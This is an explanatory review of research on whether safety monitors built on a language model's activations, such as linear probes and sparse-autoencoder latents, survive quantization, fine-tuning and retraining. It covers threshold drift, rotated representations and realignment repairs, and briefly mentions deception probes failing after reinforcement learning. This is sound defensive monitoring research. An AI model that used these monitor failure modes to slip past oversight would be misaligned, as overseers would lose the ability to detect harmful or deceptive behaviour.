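# Tracking safety-relevant features across model versions and retraining runs

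## What does a lab monitor inside a model, and what changes with a new version?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. The network has layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. In Pythia-70m, a small open model often used in this research, the list has 512 entries. Activations hold information that may never appear in the output, and AI developers use them to detect things such as a request for help with a weapon. They do this partly because the model has to compute its activations anyway, so a detector adds only a little arithmetic.

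However, such a detector is specific to the model it was built on. Labs often modify and replace their models, and each change can shift the numbers the detector depends on.

### Probes, thresholds and error rates

The standard detector is a linear probe. A developer collects prompts with labels, say harmful and harmless, records the activation *h* that each one produces at a chosen layer, and fits a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score

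*s* = *w*·*h* + *b*

comes out high for harmful prompts and low for the rest. The dot means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. With *h* = (2, 1, 0), *w* = (1, −1, 3) and *b* = 0.5, the score is 2 − 1 + 0 + 0.5 = 1.5. A threshold *T* turns the score into an alarm. If *T* is 1, this prompt sets it off.

A prompt has many tokens, though, and therefore many activations, which the developer has to reduce to one score. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) compared three ways of doing this at Anthropic. One averages the activations over the whole prompt. Another scores every token and takes the highest value of a running average. The third appends a question about whether the text is harmful and scores only the final token. The plain average did worst, because a few dangerous tokens in a long prompt have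 little effect on it.

The choice of *T* affects how often the monitor makes each kind of error. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that set off the alarm, and the true-positive rate is the share of harmful prompts that do. If 10 of 1,000 harmless prompts and 700 of 1,000 harmful ones reach *T*, the rates are 1% and 70%, and this pair is the monitor's operating point. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set *T* to the lowest score that at most 1% of a separate set of harmless prompts reach. With 1,000 such prompts, *T* is near the tenth-highest score, so its value depends on a handful of unusual prompts. Even a low false-positive rate matters because nearly all real traffic is harmless. At a million harmless prompts a day, a rate of 1% means 10,000 false alarms.

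Researchers often report a different number, AUROC, which is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one. Suppose three harmless prompts score 0, 1 and 2, and three harmful ones score 1.5, 3 and 4. The harmful prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. With *T* at 2.5, the alarm flags two of the three harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones. If an update adds 1 to every score, the order of the prompts stays the same and AUROC is still 0.89, but the alarm now flags all three harmful prompts and one of the three harmless ones. A lab that checks only AUROC will not notice this change, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. Even for a model that doesn't change, Cunningham and colleagues considered ordinary AUROC a poor guide to performance at low false-positive rates, and used a variant that focuses on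 rates between 0.1% and 10%.

### Sparse autoencoders

To build a probe, a developer must decide in advance what to look for and find labelled examples of it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network with two halves. The encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of strengths, almost all of them zero, and the decoder tries to rebuild the activation from that list. Each entry in the list has its own direction *d* in the space of activations, and the rebuilt activation is a constant plus the sum of strength times direction:

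*ĥ* = *c* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …

Training pushes *ĥ* towards the real *h* while keeping most of the *z*'s at zero. This sparsity makes the result readable. Suppose activations had only two entries and the SAE had learned three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild the activation (3, 4) from the first two directions, with strengths 3 and 4, or from the last one alone, with strength 5. Sparsity favours the single direction, and if that direction tends to be active on, say, recipes, a person can name it. Real SAEs are far bigger. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) used an SAE trained at OpenAI on GPT-4o activations. It had about 512,000 directions, of which 64 were active for any one token. Probes fitted on the strengths gave better detection than probes fitted on the raw activations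 when there was no computing power to spare for extra prompts to the model.

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes latents from features. A latent is one learned unit of an SAE, made up of the encoder's rule for when it fires and the direction the decoder adds. A feature is a property of the model itself, which a latent may or may not capture well. One feature can be spread over several latents. So the disappearance of, say, latent 4,817 is weak evidence that the model no longer represents requests for explosives.

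Researchers usually compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite, regardless of length. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Cosine similarity is one of several standards for calling two latents the same, and the standards can disagree. It also assumes that both directions use the same coordinates, which may not be true of two versions of a model.

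### Four kinds of new version

A monitor is a set of numbers tied to a specific location in a model, such as layer 14, a particular set of 512 weights, or latent 4,817 of a particular SAE. Whether that location is still meaningful in a new version depends on how the lab made that version.

| Change | Layer number | Coordinates of the activation | Latent numbers, if the lab keeps the old SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
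| Quantization: the same weights at lower precision | Same | Nearly the same, unless the method rotates them | Same |
| Fine-tuning: further training of the same weights, usually on a narrower task | Same | Same at first, then they drift | Same, though what sets a latent off can change |
| A later checkpoint of the same training run | Same | Drift, generally more over a longer stretch of training | Same, but the SAE may fit badly |
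| A fresh run from new random weights | Same depth at best | Unrelated | Meaningless |

Quantization rounds a model's weights, for instance from 16 bits each to 4, so that the model takes fewer computing resources to run. Most methods keep each weight in the same position but change its value slightly.

Fine-tuning either changes a model's original weights or, as is often the case, leaves them alone and trains small extra matrices that are added to them. The second technique is called LoRA, and a lab can keep the matrices separate or merge them into the weights. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) restricts the word "update" to these two kinds of change. Both keep the architecture and the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), so layer 12 before the update is still layer 12 after it. Old probes often got worse after fine-tuning. New probes trained on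 the updated activations recovered most of the lost performance, so the model usually still separated the harmful cases from the rest, but along a somewhat different direction. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes the risk to old probes in the same terms.

The drift can be much larger between checkpoints of one run, because the model may still be learning the basics. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) followed SAE latents through seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. After 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, the roughly fifty most persistent features in each model already fired on close to their final set of tokens, but their decoder directions were still close to random relative to their final directions. A monitor defined by a feature's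 direction at step 1,000 would have been useless by the end of training, even though the feature was still there.

A fresh training run starts from new random numbers, so nothing makes its coordinates match those of the old model. If the architecture also changes, it may be impossible even to try the old monitor. Shire and Kim had to leave out the step from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, two generations of Google's open models, because the activations have a different length and the old *w* can't be applied to them.

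A version number does not identify which of these changes took place. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, Meta changed how the 8-billion-parameter model encodes token positions, to extend its maximum input from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens. Mistral enlarged the vocabulary of its 7B Instruct model from 32,000 to 32,768 tokens between v0.2 and v0.3. Tokenizers also change between versions of closed models. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, quotes Anthropic's estimate that Claude Opus 4.7 splits the same text into 1 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before. Anthropic's *migration guide* gives about 30% more tokens for Claude Sonnet 5 than for Sonnet 4.6. A new tokenizer does not prove that the developer started a fresh training run, but it affects a monitor because the fortieth token, for example, is now a different piece of text, and averages over tokens are taken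 over different units.

### Why a copied direction can mean nothing

In a simple example, a network's activations have two entries. In the old version, the first entry records how harmful a request is, and the second records how formal its language is, with negative values for casual language. The probe has *w* = (1, 0), *b* = 0 and *T* = 2, so its score equals the first entry. A harmful, fairly formal request with activation (3, 1) scores 3 and sets off the alarm. A harmless, very casual request with activation (0, −3) scores 0 and passes.

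Now suppose the lab retrains the network from new random weights, and the new network computes exactly the same function but with its activations rotated by 90 degrees, so that (*x*, *y*) becomes (−*y*, *x*). The harmful request is now at (−1, 3) and the casual one at (3, 0). The new network's next layer uses the second entry to detect harm. That entry is still 3 for the harmful request, so the output is unchanged. The copied probe still uses the first entry, so it scores the harmful request −1 and misses it, but scores the harmless casual one 3 and flags it. The probe now detects casual language instead of harm, and this change can't be seen in the model's behaviour. The correct direction is now (0, 1), whose cosine with the copied one is 0.

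Real transformers, the architecture behind current language models, allow this freedom. *SliceGPT* (2024), a paper on compressing models, proves that one can rotate the activations that pass between a transformer's blocks and undo the rotation in the neighbouring weights without changing the output. The normalization step between blocks doesn't interfere, because it rescales an activation by its overall size, which a rotation doesn't change. *SpinQuant* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) rotates a model's activations before rounding to spread out extreme values, which otherwise make rounding inaccurate. Meta used this method to make small Llama 3.2 models, which it announced in *Introducing quantized Llama models with increased speed and a reduced memory footprint* (2024). This form of quantization does move the coordinates. Someone who has the rotation matrix can rotate the probe to match,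 but someone who copies the old probe across without knowing about the rotation gets the alarm for casual language.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine Pythia-70m models that differ only in their seed and looked for the rotation that best turns one model's activations into another's. By a standard measure, these rotations were 31.99 away from no rotation at all, almost the same as the 32.00 expected for a completely random rotation in 512 dimensions. Between step 3,000 and the last step of a single run, the distance was 16.81, about half as much. Rotation did not explain all the differences between separately trained models. After it was undone, the firing of SAE latents in two models correlated at 0.25 to 0.44 on average, depending on the layer, which is far from a match but much higher than the near-zero correlations without the correction. These results come from small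 models and one researcher.

Two other results support this. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes that no axis is special in theory, but some become so in practice. Earlier work attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm whose updates depend on the choice of axes. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) compared image autoencoders trained from five seeds each and found no single type of transformation that accounts for the differences between runs. The two-dimensional example therefore shows that a copied direction can fail completely while the model behaves identically, but not that turning the direction back will always repair it.

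### The model changed, or the dictionary did

A lab that uses SAEs can also lose track of a feature for reasons unrelated to the model. If latent 4,817 fired on requests for explosives in the old version and fires on semicolons in the new one, but the lab trained a new SAE for the new version, the difference is not evidence that the model changed. The latents of an SAE have no natural order. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that shuffling them, encoder and decoder together, gives the same SAE with different numbers. Two training runs might therefore learn the same dictionary under different numbers, as *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) notes. The latents themselves can also differ between runs, even when the model is unchanged. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on one model, with the same data in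 the same order and only the seed different, and many latents in one had no close counterpart in the other.

If the lab keeps the old SAE and changes only the model, each latent keeps its number, its rule for firing and its direction. But the new model produces different activations, so latent 4,817 may fire on different things or not at all.

The two causes call for different remedies, and holding one side fixed helps separate them. Duan froze the probes and changed the model. Suvorikova and colleagues compare SAEs that read the same layer of one fixed model, so any difference comes from the dictionaries. Tracking features through training tends to mix the two causes. Stecher and colleagues trained a separate SAE at every checkpoint, so when a latent has no match at the next one, either the model or the new SAE could be responsible. As a control, they repeated the work with new initial weights.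 Using a single SAE throughout can also fail. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) fitted SAEs to 32 snapshots of the matrix that Pythia-160M uses to turn its last activation into predictions. Separate SAEs for each snapshot did not number their latents consistently, and one SAE trained on the final snapshot failed on the early ones.

### The same feature, or the same alarm?

When a lab has a monitor and a new model version, it mainly needs to know whether the feature is still the same one, and whether the alarm still goes off for about the same share of harmless prompts and about the same share of harmful ones as before.

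Whether the feature is still the same and whether the alarm still works are separate questions. If an update adds 1 to every score, the feature may be intact, but the old alarm threshold will no longer flag the same prompts. An update might also make a probe respond mainly to the names of chemicals. If most harmful prompts in the lab's test set contain such names, the error rates would look the same as before, but the probe could miss a harmful request that names no chemical. A lab with plenty of labelled examples can train a new probe without checking whether the feature is still the same. For rare behaviour, the lab has too few examples to measure error rates, so its trust in the alarm rests largely on the claim that the feature hasn't changed.

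A similar problem arises in ontology matching, where researchers work out which terms in one formal vocabulary correspond to which in another. The vocabularies might be lists of anatomical terms that separate groups drew up or later revised. The field has two decades of public tests that use expert-checked mappings as the answer key, but nobody has a comparable answer key for features inside a model.

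## Do monitors built on one version still work on the next?

The direct test is to train a probe on one version, then apply it unchanged to the next version's activations on labelled prompts. Several researchers did this in 2026, all with open models, whose activations anyone can read. Their results seem to disagree. In one study, nearly half the probes got clearly worse after fine-tuning. In two others, the probes ranked prompts almost as well as before. But in one of those two, a single update made an alarm go off about fifteen times as often on harmless prompts.

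### AUROC after quantization and fine-tuning

Duan ran the test with the most combinations, on two models already tuned as assistants, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The probes covered four properties. One probe separated harmful requests from harmless ones, and another detected personal data. A third, which Duan calls refusal-compliance, separated unsafe requests from safe ones containing alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Its prompts came from XSTest, a public test set. The last probe separated high-stakes from low-stakes situations in prompts that Duan generated from templates. Each probe read the final token of the prompt at one of six layers, and Duan trained it five times on different subsets of the data.

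The twelve updates were five kinds of quantization and seven fine-tunes. Three of the fine-tunes were LoRA adapters, one each for following general instructions, refusing unsafe requests and removing personal data from text. Three more were the same adapters merged into the model's weights. The seventh was a QLoRA adapter, which is a LoRA adapter trained on top of a model with 4-bit weights. Two models, four properties, twelve updates, six layers and five training subsets make 2,880 combinations, or cells. Three of the quantization methods had no public Gemma version, which left 2,520 cells.

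Duan fixed the criteria before the full run. A cell has a "big drop" if the frozen probe's AUROC falls by 0.05 or more, and an "operational failure" if its AUROC after the update is below 0.70. Only probes that started at 0.75 or higher count. Every operational failure is therefore also a big drop, but a fall from 0.95 to 0.89 is only a big drop.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Operational failures |
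|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights only (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The median LoRA cell lost less than 0.05, but 43% of cells lost more, because the damage varies widely across combinations of property and layer. LoRA and merged LoRA broke almost exactly the same cells, as expected, since merging only changes where a lab stores the adjustment. QLoRA did the most damage, although 4-bit quantization on its own did very little.

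Big drops were also much more common for some properties than others, affecting 57% of the privacy cells, 36% of the harmfulness cells, 21% of the high-stakes cells and 8% of the refusal-compliance cells. These figures cover both fine-tuning and quantization, but quantization caused only 16 of the 768 big drops. After fine-tuning alone, at least 82% of privacy cells and at most 12% of refusal-compliance cells had a big drop. Duan suggests that the presence of particular personal details is a narrow property, which may lie along a direction where activations vary little and which fine-tuning displaces easily. Two of the seven fine-tunes also targeted this property directly by teaching the model to remove personal data. But the adapter trained for refusals left the refusal-compliance probes mostly intact, so retraining a behaviour doesn't always break the probe for it.

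AUROC understates some of the damage. The median harmfulness probe lost only 0.024 of AUROC, but the share of harmful prompts it caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 10 percentage points. The 10-point figure is rough because each test set had at most about 150 harmless prompts, so a 1% false-positive rate amounts to only one or two prompts.

The 2,520 cells are also weaker evidence than 2,520 independent results would be, because they come from two models and a handful of adapters, and five cells at a time differ only in which subset of the data trained the probe. Duan did train the safety adapter from three seeds and got similar losses, so one unlucky training run doesn't explain them. A predictor that used only information available before the update ranked the cells by expected damage. Its ranking correlated with the real one at 0.72 for an unseen family of updates, compared with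 0.58 for the best table of past averages. The advantage almost disappeared for an unseen model (0.67 compared with 0.64).

The result for quantization has some independent support. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) measured how far several concepts lie from their opposites inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The distance for harmful content changed the most, falling from 5.67 standard deviations at 16 bits to 5.42 at 4 bits. But neither study shows that an old threshold still works after quantization. An anonymous 2026 submission on compressed models, which Shire and Kim summarise, found that a harm probe flagged fewer prompts at a fixed threshold after pruning, which compresses a model by deleting weights.

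### Evidence that the signal moved

Duan trained new probes after the updates, and their results indicate that the property had usually moved to a different direction rather than disappeared. Across 42 cells, the median new probe recovered 98.1% of the lost AUROC, which would have been impossible if fine-tuning had erased the information. For example, if the old probe's AUROC had fallen from 0.95 to 0.85, a typical new probe would reach about 0.948.

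In some cases, the information becomes easier for a newly trained probe to detect in a later version. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained new probes to distinguish true from false statements on several versions of OLMo-3, an open model with published intermediate checkpoints. Probes trained on the model after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, made fewer errors than probes trained on the original model, regardless of the number of labelled examples.

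Even if a new probe works, it may not be detecting the same feature as the old one, because a high AUROC on an easy test set may reflect only vocabulary. The forum post *harmfulness directions in olmo* tested how well harmfulness directions separate harmful prompts from ordinary instructions at many OLMo checkpoints. AUROC was already about 0.9 at the earliest checkpoints, including some where training had barely begun. A network with so little training can hardly represent harm. The directions were probably picking up a few telling words that separate the two sets of prompts, since activations carry those words from the start.

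### When the ranking holds but the alarm does not

Shire and Kim tested how well a probe works after a model update if both the probe and its threshold stay the same. They used 16 public updates and tested two of them on two datasets, which gave 18 cells (pairs of update and dataset). The first group had six updates from a base model (a model trained only to predict text) to an assistant made from it, and one from a base model to the next base version. The second group had nine updates, mostly from one assistant version to the next or between stages of post-training. For each cell, they averaged the activations over tokens, chose the layer that worked best on the old version and set the threshold, *T*, for 1% false positives. Since a few unusual prompts can determine *T*, they redrew the split between threshold-setting and test prompts 1,000 times and averaged the results.

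They say a monitor "fails closed" if its false-positive rate at least doubles, and "fails open" if it falls to half or less. Ten of the 18 cells failed closed, one failed open, and seven did neither. The table gives five of the 18 cells.

| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to assistant | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
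| OLMo-2-7B, base to first post-training stage | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| OLMo-2-7B, second post-training stage to final | 1.06 | 83.1% → 83.5% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio in the table is higher than 15 because it averages the ratios from the separate splits.) At a million harmless prompts a day, that is about 141,000 extra false alarms a day. The AUROC fell by 0.0058, and no other cell had a larger change in AUROC. By Duan's criteria, none of the 18 monitors is stale.

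In all ten cells that failed closed, the monitor also caught more harmful prompts than before, so the downside was extra false alarms. The failure after the Mistral-7B-Instruct update is more dangerous because the monitor's detection rate halved, and its operators would have noticed only fewer alarms, which they can easily mistake for good news.

After an update, a monitor can wrongly flag many more safe prompts that only sound dangerous. When Mistral went from its base to its assistant version, the share of XSTest's safe prompts flagged by a probe at layer 16 rose from 5.3% to 48.0%. A general comparison of the two versions' activations would not have been a reliable warning. For Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, a standard similarity score with a maximum of 1 was at least 0.993 at every layer, yet the false-positive rate tripled.

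### A shift and a stretch

Why does the false-positive rate move so much when the ranking hardly changes? Shire and Kim's answer is that an update mostly shifts the scores of harmless prompts and spreads them out or squeezes them together. Their "two-moment model" needs only the mean and the standard deviation of those scores, *μ*₀ and *σ*₀ before the update and *μ*₁ and *σ*₁ after it. It turns each old score *x* into

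*x*′ = *μ*₁ + (*x* − *μ*₀) × *σ*₁/*σ*₀

and then counts how many of the new scores reach *T*. If this count is close to the real number of false alarms, the shift and the stretch explain the change.

Suppose the harmless scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that a threshold of 2.326 flags 1% of them. An update raises the mean to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.2. The threshold is now (2.326 − 0.5)/1.2 = 1.52 standard deviations above the mean, so it flags about 6.4% of harmless scores. The change in mean alone would have raised the rate to 3.4%, and the change in standard deviation alone to 2.6%.

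If the harmful scores have mean 3 and standard deviation 1, the same shift and stretch raises their mean to 4.1 and their standard deviation to 1.2. The ranking of prompts doesn't change, so AUROC stays at 0.98, but the alarm catches 93% of harmful prompts instead of 75%. The cells that failed closed show this pattern.

The example also shows why strict thresholds are fragile. A threshold set for 5% false positives would be at 1.645, and the same update would raise the rate to 17%, or 3.4 times the target, compared with 6.4 times for the stricter threshold. In the real data, five of the 18 cells failed closed at a 5% target, compared with ten at 1%.

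For their second group of updates, Shire and Kim wrote down in advance how well the model should do. Its estimate was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in the false-alarm rate for 57 of the 63 combinations of update and layer. Many of those were easy because the rate had hardly changed. Among the 22 combinations where the rate had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the model was within that margin in 17, compared with 9 for a version with the shift but no stretch. The model takes its new mean and spread from the same prompts used to count the false alarms, so it explains the changes after the fact rather than forecasting them.

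The content of the training data also seems to matter. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B separately on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and Alpaca, a set of general instructions. On a logarithmic scale, the safety version missed the 1% target by 5.5 to 5.8 times as much as the Alpaca version. The errors were largest after 25 steps, the shortest run, and smaller after 400. Each dataset had only one training run, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

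In both versions, the average harmless activation moved almost at right angles to the probe's direction. The cosine was about 0.04 for the safety data and below 0.004 for the general data, compared with about 0.012 for a random direction. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training pushes harmless prompts slightly towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful. Even a small shift greatly changes how many harmless prompts are flagged, because the threshold is in the tail of the distribution.

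### A rotated direction can still rank prompts

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, looked at larger changes to the model. Tsatsos used the 450 XSTest prompts to train a harmfulness probe on each of four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model. One successor was the assistant made by the base model's developer, and the other was a distilled model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base on 800,000 samples curated with its stronger reasoning model, R1.

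The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and −0.015 to +0.053 on a separate set of prompts.

Geometry partly explains this. A probe measures only movement along its own direction. If the gap between safe and unsafe prompts turns 30° away from that direction, the part along it shrinks to cos 30°, or 87%, of its former length. For normally distributed scores with equal spread, AUROC would then fall from 0.93 to about 0.90. On the distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a newly trained probe achieves, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles. Some of the rotation was probably in directions that the probes do not measure. Across the eight successors, the size of the angle did not predict the change in AUROC.

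The average changes are small, but they come from few prompts and are uncertain. For one distilled model, the range of plausible changes extends to −0.045, close to what Duan counts as a big drop.

As in Shire and Kim's tests, the ranking held up but the false-positive rate changed. Tsatsos used each probe's default threshold of zero, which isn't set to give any particular false-positive rate. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the distilled models.

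### Where the studies agree and where they conflict

The studies seem to disagree in much of this because they measured different things. Tsatsos's stable rankings are compatible with Shire and Kim's fifteenfold rise in false alarms, because AUROC measures ranking and ignores the threshold, which false alarms depend on. Duan and Tsatsos also agree on XSTest, which both used. Duan's XSTest probes were the stable ones, with a median loss of 0.005.

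The results for harmfulness probes are harder to reconcile. Duan found big drops in 36% of those cells using WildGuardMix, a public set of harmful and harmless prompts. Shire and Kim used the same dataset in 11 of their 18 cells and found no big drops. Probes on their own LoRA fine-tunes lost a median of about 0.009, compared with 0.037 in Duan's. Bakker and Louizos, who also tested frozen probes under LoRA, found average losses of 5 to 10 points, which is closer to Duan's result. Shire and Kim say they cannot explain the difference.

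Some of the difference between the two results may come from how the researchers trained and evaluated their probes. Shire and Kim trained on 3,200 prompts and reported the best layer, while Duan trained on about 600 and counted all six layers. Shire and Kim also saw AUROC fall by as much as 0.106 at layers other than the best one.

Another candidate is which tokens the probe reads. An assistant model receives each message inside a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show who is speaking. Duan read the final token of this formatted prompt, which comes after the user's text. Shire and Kim averaged over the text, and Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens of a prompt without a template.

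*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) gives a reason to think that the position a probe reads matters. Laubrock swapped internal states between checkpoints from before and after a stage of post-training to find which positions carried a change in the model's answers. From the middle layers onwards, only the states after the text carried the change. A probe on the final token therefore reads a position where post-training changes a lot. Duan found that probes on the model's response lost even more (0.082 against 0.030), which fits this account because the response also comes after the text.

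Which tokens a monitor reads can affect whether it fails open or closed after an update. When Shire and Kim used their usual averaging over tokens, the update from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct made the monitor fail closed. When they read only the last token and reselected the layer accordingly, the same update made it fail open.

Input format also makes it hard to compare kinds of update. In Shire and Kim's first group, which turned base models into assistants, eight of nine cells failed closed. In the second, which updated existing assistants, two of nine did. But they fed the first group raw text and most of the second group templated text, so some or all of the difference could come from the format rather than the kind of update.

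### Across the stages of post-training

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example dialogues. The model then goes through a preference stage, where it learns to favour the better of two answers, and often through reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. If monitors degrade mostly at one stage, a lab could concentrate its checks there.

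Several results suggest that monitors degrade most during supervised fine-tuning. In Shire and Kim's tests of OLMo-2, the false-positive rate rose 5.9-fold at that stage, then by only 5% and 6% at the next two. The inputs also switched from raw text to a chat template at the supervised stage, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole rise. They also describe two anonymous submissions from October 2026. *Fighting the Drift* compared frozen probes with probes retrained at each of the three stages of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B, and most of the gap appeared after supervised fine-tuning. *The Base Case* tested OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B with a threshold set for 5% false positives. The rankings held but the false-positive rate drifted, and it moved less when an already post-trained model was updated than when the base model was.

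Studies of other properties have found a similar pattern. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested how well probes recover information that OLMo-2-7B has picked up from its prompt. Their accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 at the supervised stage and then levelled off. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning created and erased many features, while reinforcement learning changed few. Tsatsos left out models trained by reinforcement learning alone because their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of the base model, so they would barely test whether a probe still works after training.

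The closest test on checkpoints from before post-training measures capability rather than safety. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on one checkpoint's activations to predict whether the model would solve a task, and found that the networks remained useful on later checkpoints. These networks use activations from many layers, so the result may not apply to a linear probe at a single layer.

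Almost all of this evidence is about harmful requests, which a model can often recognise from the prompt alone. Deception is different, and the only available figure for it is second-hand. *The Probe Went Silent* (bigsnarfdude, 2026) reports, from a paper by the research organisation FAR.AI, that the AUROC of deception probes outside the domain of the training task fell from 0.991 to 0.376 during ordinary reinforcement learning on code, with no penalty for being detected. A lab that monitors for deception therefore can't assume that its probes will keep working through reinforcement learning.

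## Can a monitor be repaired or moved without new labels?

Training a new probe on labelled examples from the new version usually restores the ranking, but labels are expensive, especially for rare behaviour. To avoid needing new labels, a lab can convert the new model's activations into the old model's coordinates, keep the old probe and move only the threshold, or build the monitor from the start on a description of activations that doesn't depend on any one model's coordinates.

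### Mapping new activations onto old ones

Realignment uses ordinary prompts without labels. The lab runs each prompt through both versions of the model and records the activations at the same layer. It then fits a matrix that maps each new activation close to the old one for the same prompt. From then on, it applies this matrix to every new activation before using the old probe, with *w*, *b* and *T* unchanged.

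Let *X* be a table with one new activation per row and *Y* the same table for the old version, after subtracting each version's average activation, *μ*new and *μ*old. Ridge regression chooses the matrix *M* that minimises

‖*XM* − *Y*‖² + *λ*‖*M*‖²

where ‖·‖² means the sum of the squares of all entries. The first term measures how far the mapped activations are from the old ones. The second penalises large entries in *M*, which keeps the map from fitting accidents of the sample. The solution is

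*M* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + *λI*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*Y*

where ᵀ swaps rows and columns and *I* is the matrix that changes nothing. A new activation *h* then becomes *μ*old + (*h* − *μ*new)*M*.

An orthogonal Procrustes map allows only rotations and reflections. It minimises ‖*XQ* − *Y*‖² subject to *Q*ᵀ*Q* = *I*. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives the standard solution, which uses the singular value decomposition *X*ᵀ*Y* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ. Here *U* and *V* are rotations or reflections, and Σ holds only stretches. Dropping Σ gives *Q* = *UV*ᵀ.

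In the earlier example, retraining rotated the network's activations by 90 degrees, which put the harmful request at (−1, 3) and the harmless casual one at (3, 0). Given enough paired prompts, Procrustes finds the reverse rotation, which maps (*x*, *y*) to (*y*, −*x*). This returns the two requests to (3, 1) and (0, −3), and the old probe again scores them 3 and 0.

A lab can also convert the probe once instead of every activation. The new weights are *w*′ = *Qw* and the new constant is *b*′ = *b* + *w*·*μ*old − *w*′·*μ*new. Keeping the old constant would shift every score, so the threshold would no longer be valid. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) applies an equivalent correction when it moves a classifier's final layer from one network to another.

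Ridge maps also work between activations of different lengths. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fits one map in each direction and shows that the probe needs the map from new to old, even though the probe moves from old to new. Steering, which adds a direction to the activations to change what the model does, uses the opposite map. Procrustes can be extended to unequal lengths too, but *Spherical Interpolation for Backward-Compatible Multimodal Representations* (2026) explains that if the new activations are longer, the map keeps only the part that best matches the old space. The old probe can't detect anything the new model encodes in the discarded part.

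Maps between small models of different sizes have worked well on easy properties. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) moved a probe for positive and negative sentiment from Pythia-70m to two larger Pythia models, using 2,000 unlabelled pairs. The moved probe reached 98.5% and 98.9% of the AUROC of a probe trained on the larger model's own labels. This ratio makes the transfer look better than it is, since random guessing would score at least 50%. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) found that probes moved between Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m were about as accurate as native ones.

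### Good rankings, poor false-positive rates

Duan tried realignment on 216 cells. In 105 of them the old probe had not degraded enough to need repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. The criterion was lenient, because a repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC above 0.70. A probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.65 and came back to 0.71 would have counted as repaired.

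The actual recoveries were much better than that. The privacy probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15, and the best realigned versions reached 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. The harmfulness probes returned to 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951. As a check, Duan replaced the map with a random rotation, and separately fitted it on pairs shuffled so that the two activations came from different prompts. Both made the probes far worse, so the repair depends on the correct pairing. Duan had also planned more demanding repairs for cells where realignment failed, but it failed in none of them, so the experiment doesn't show how those repairs compare.

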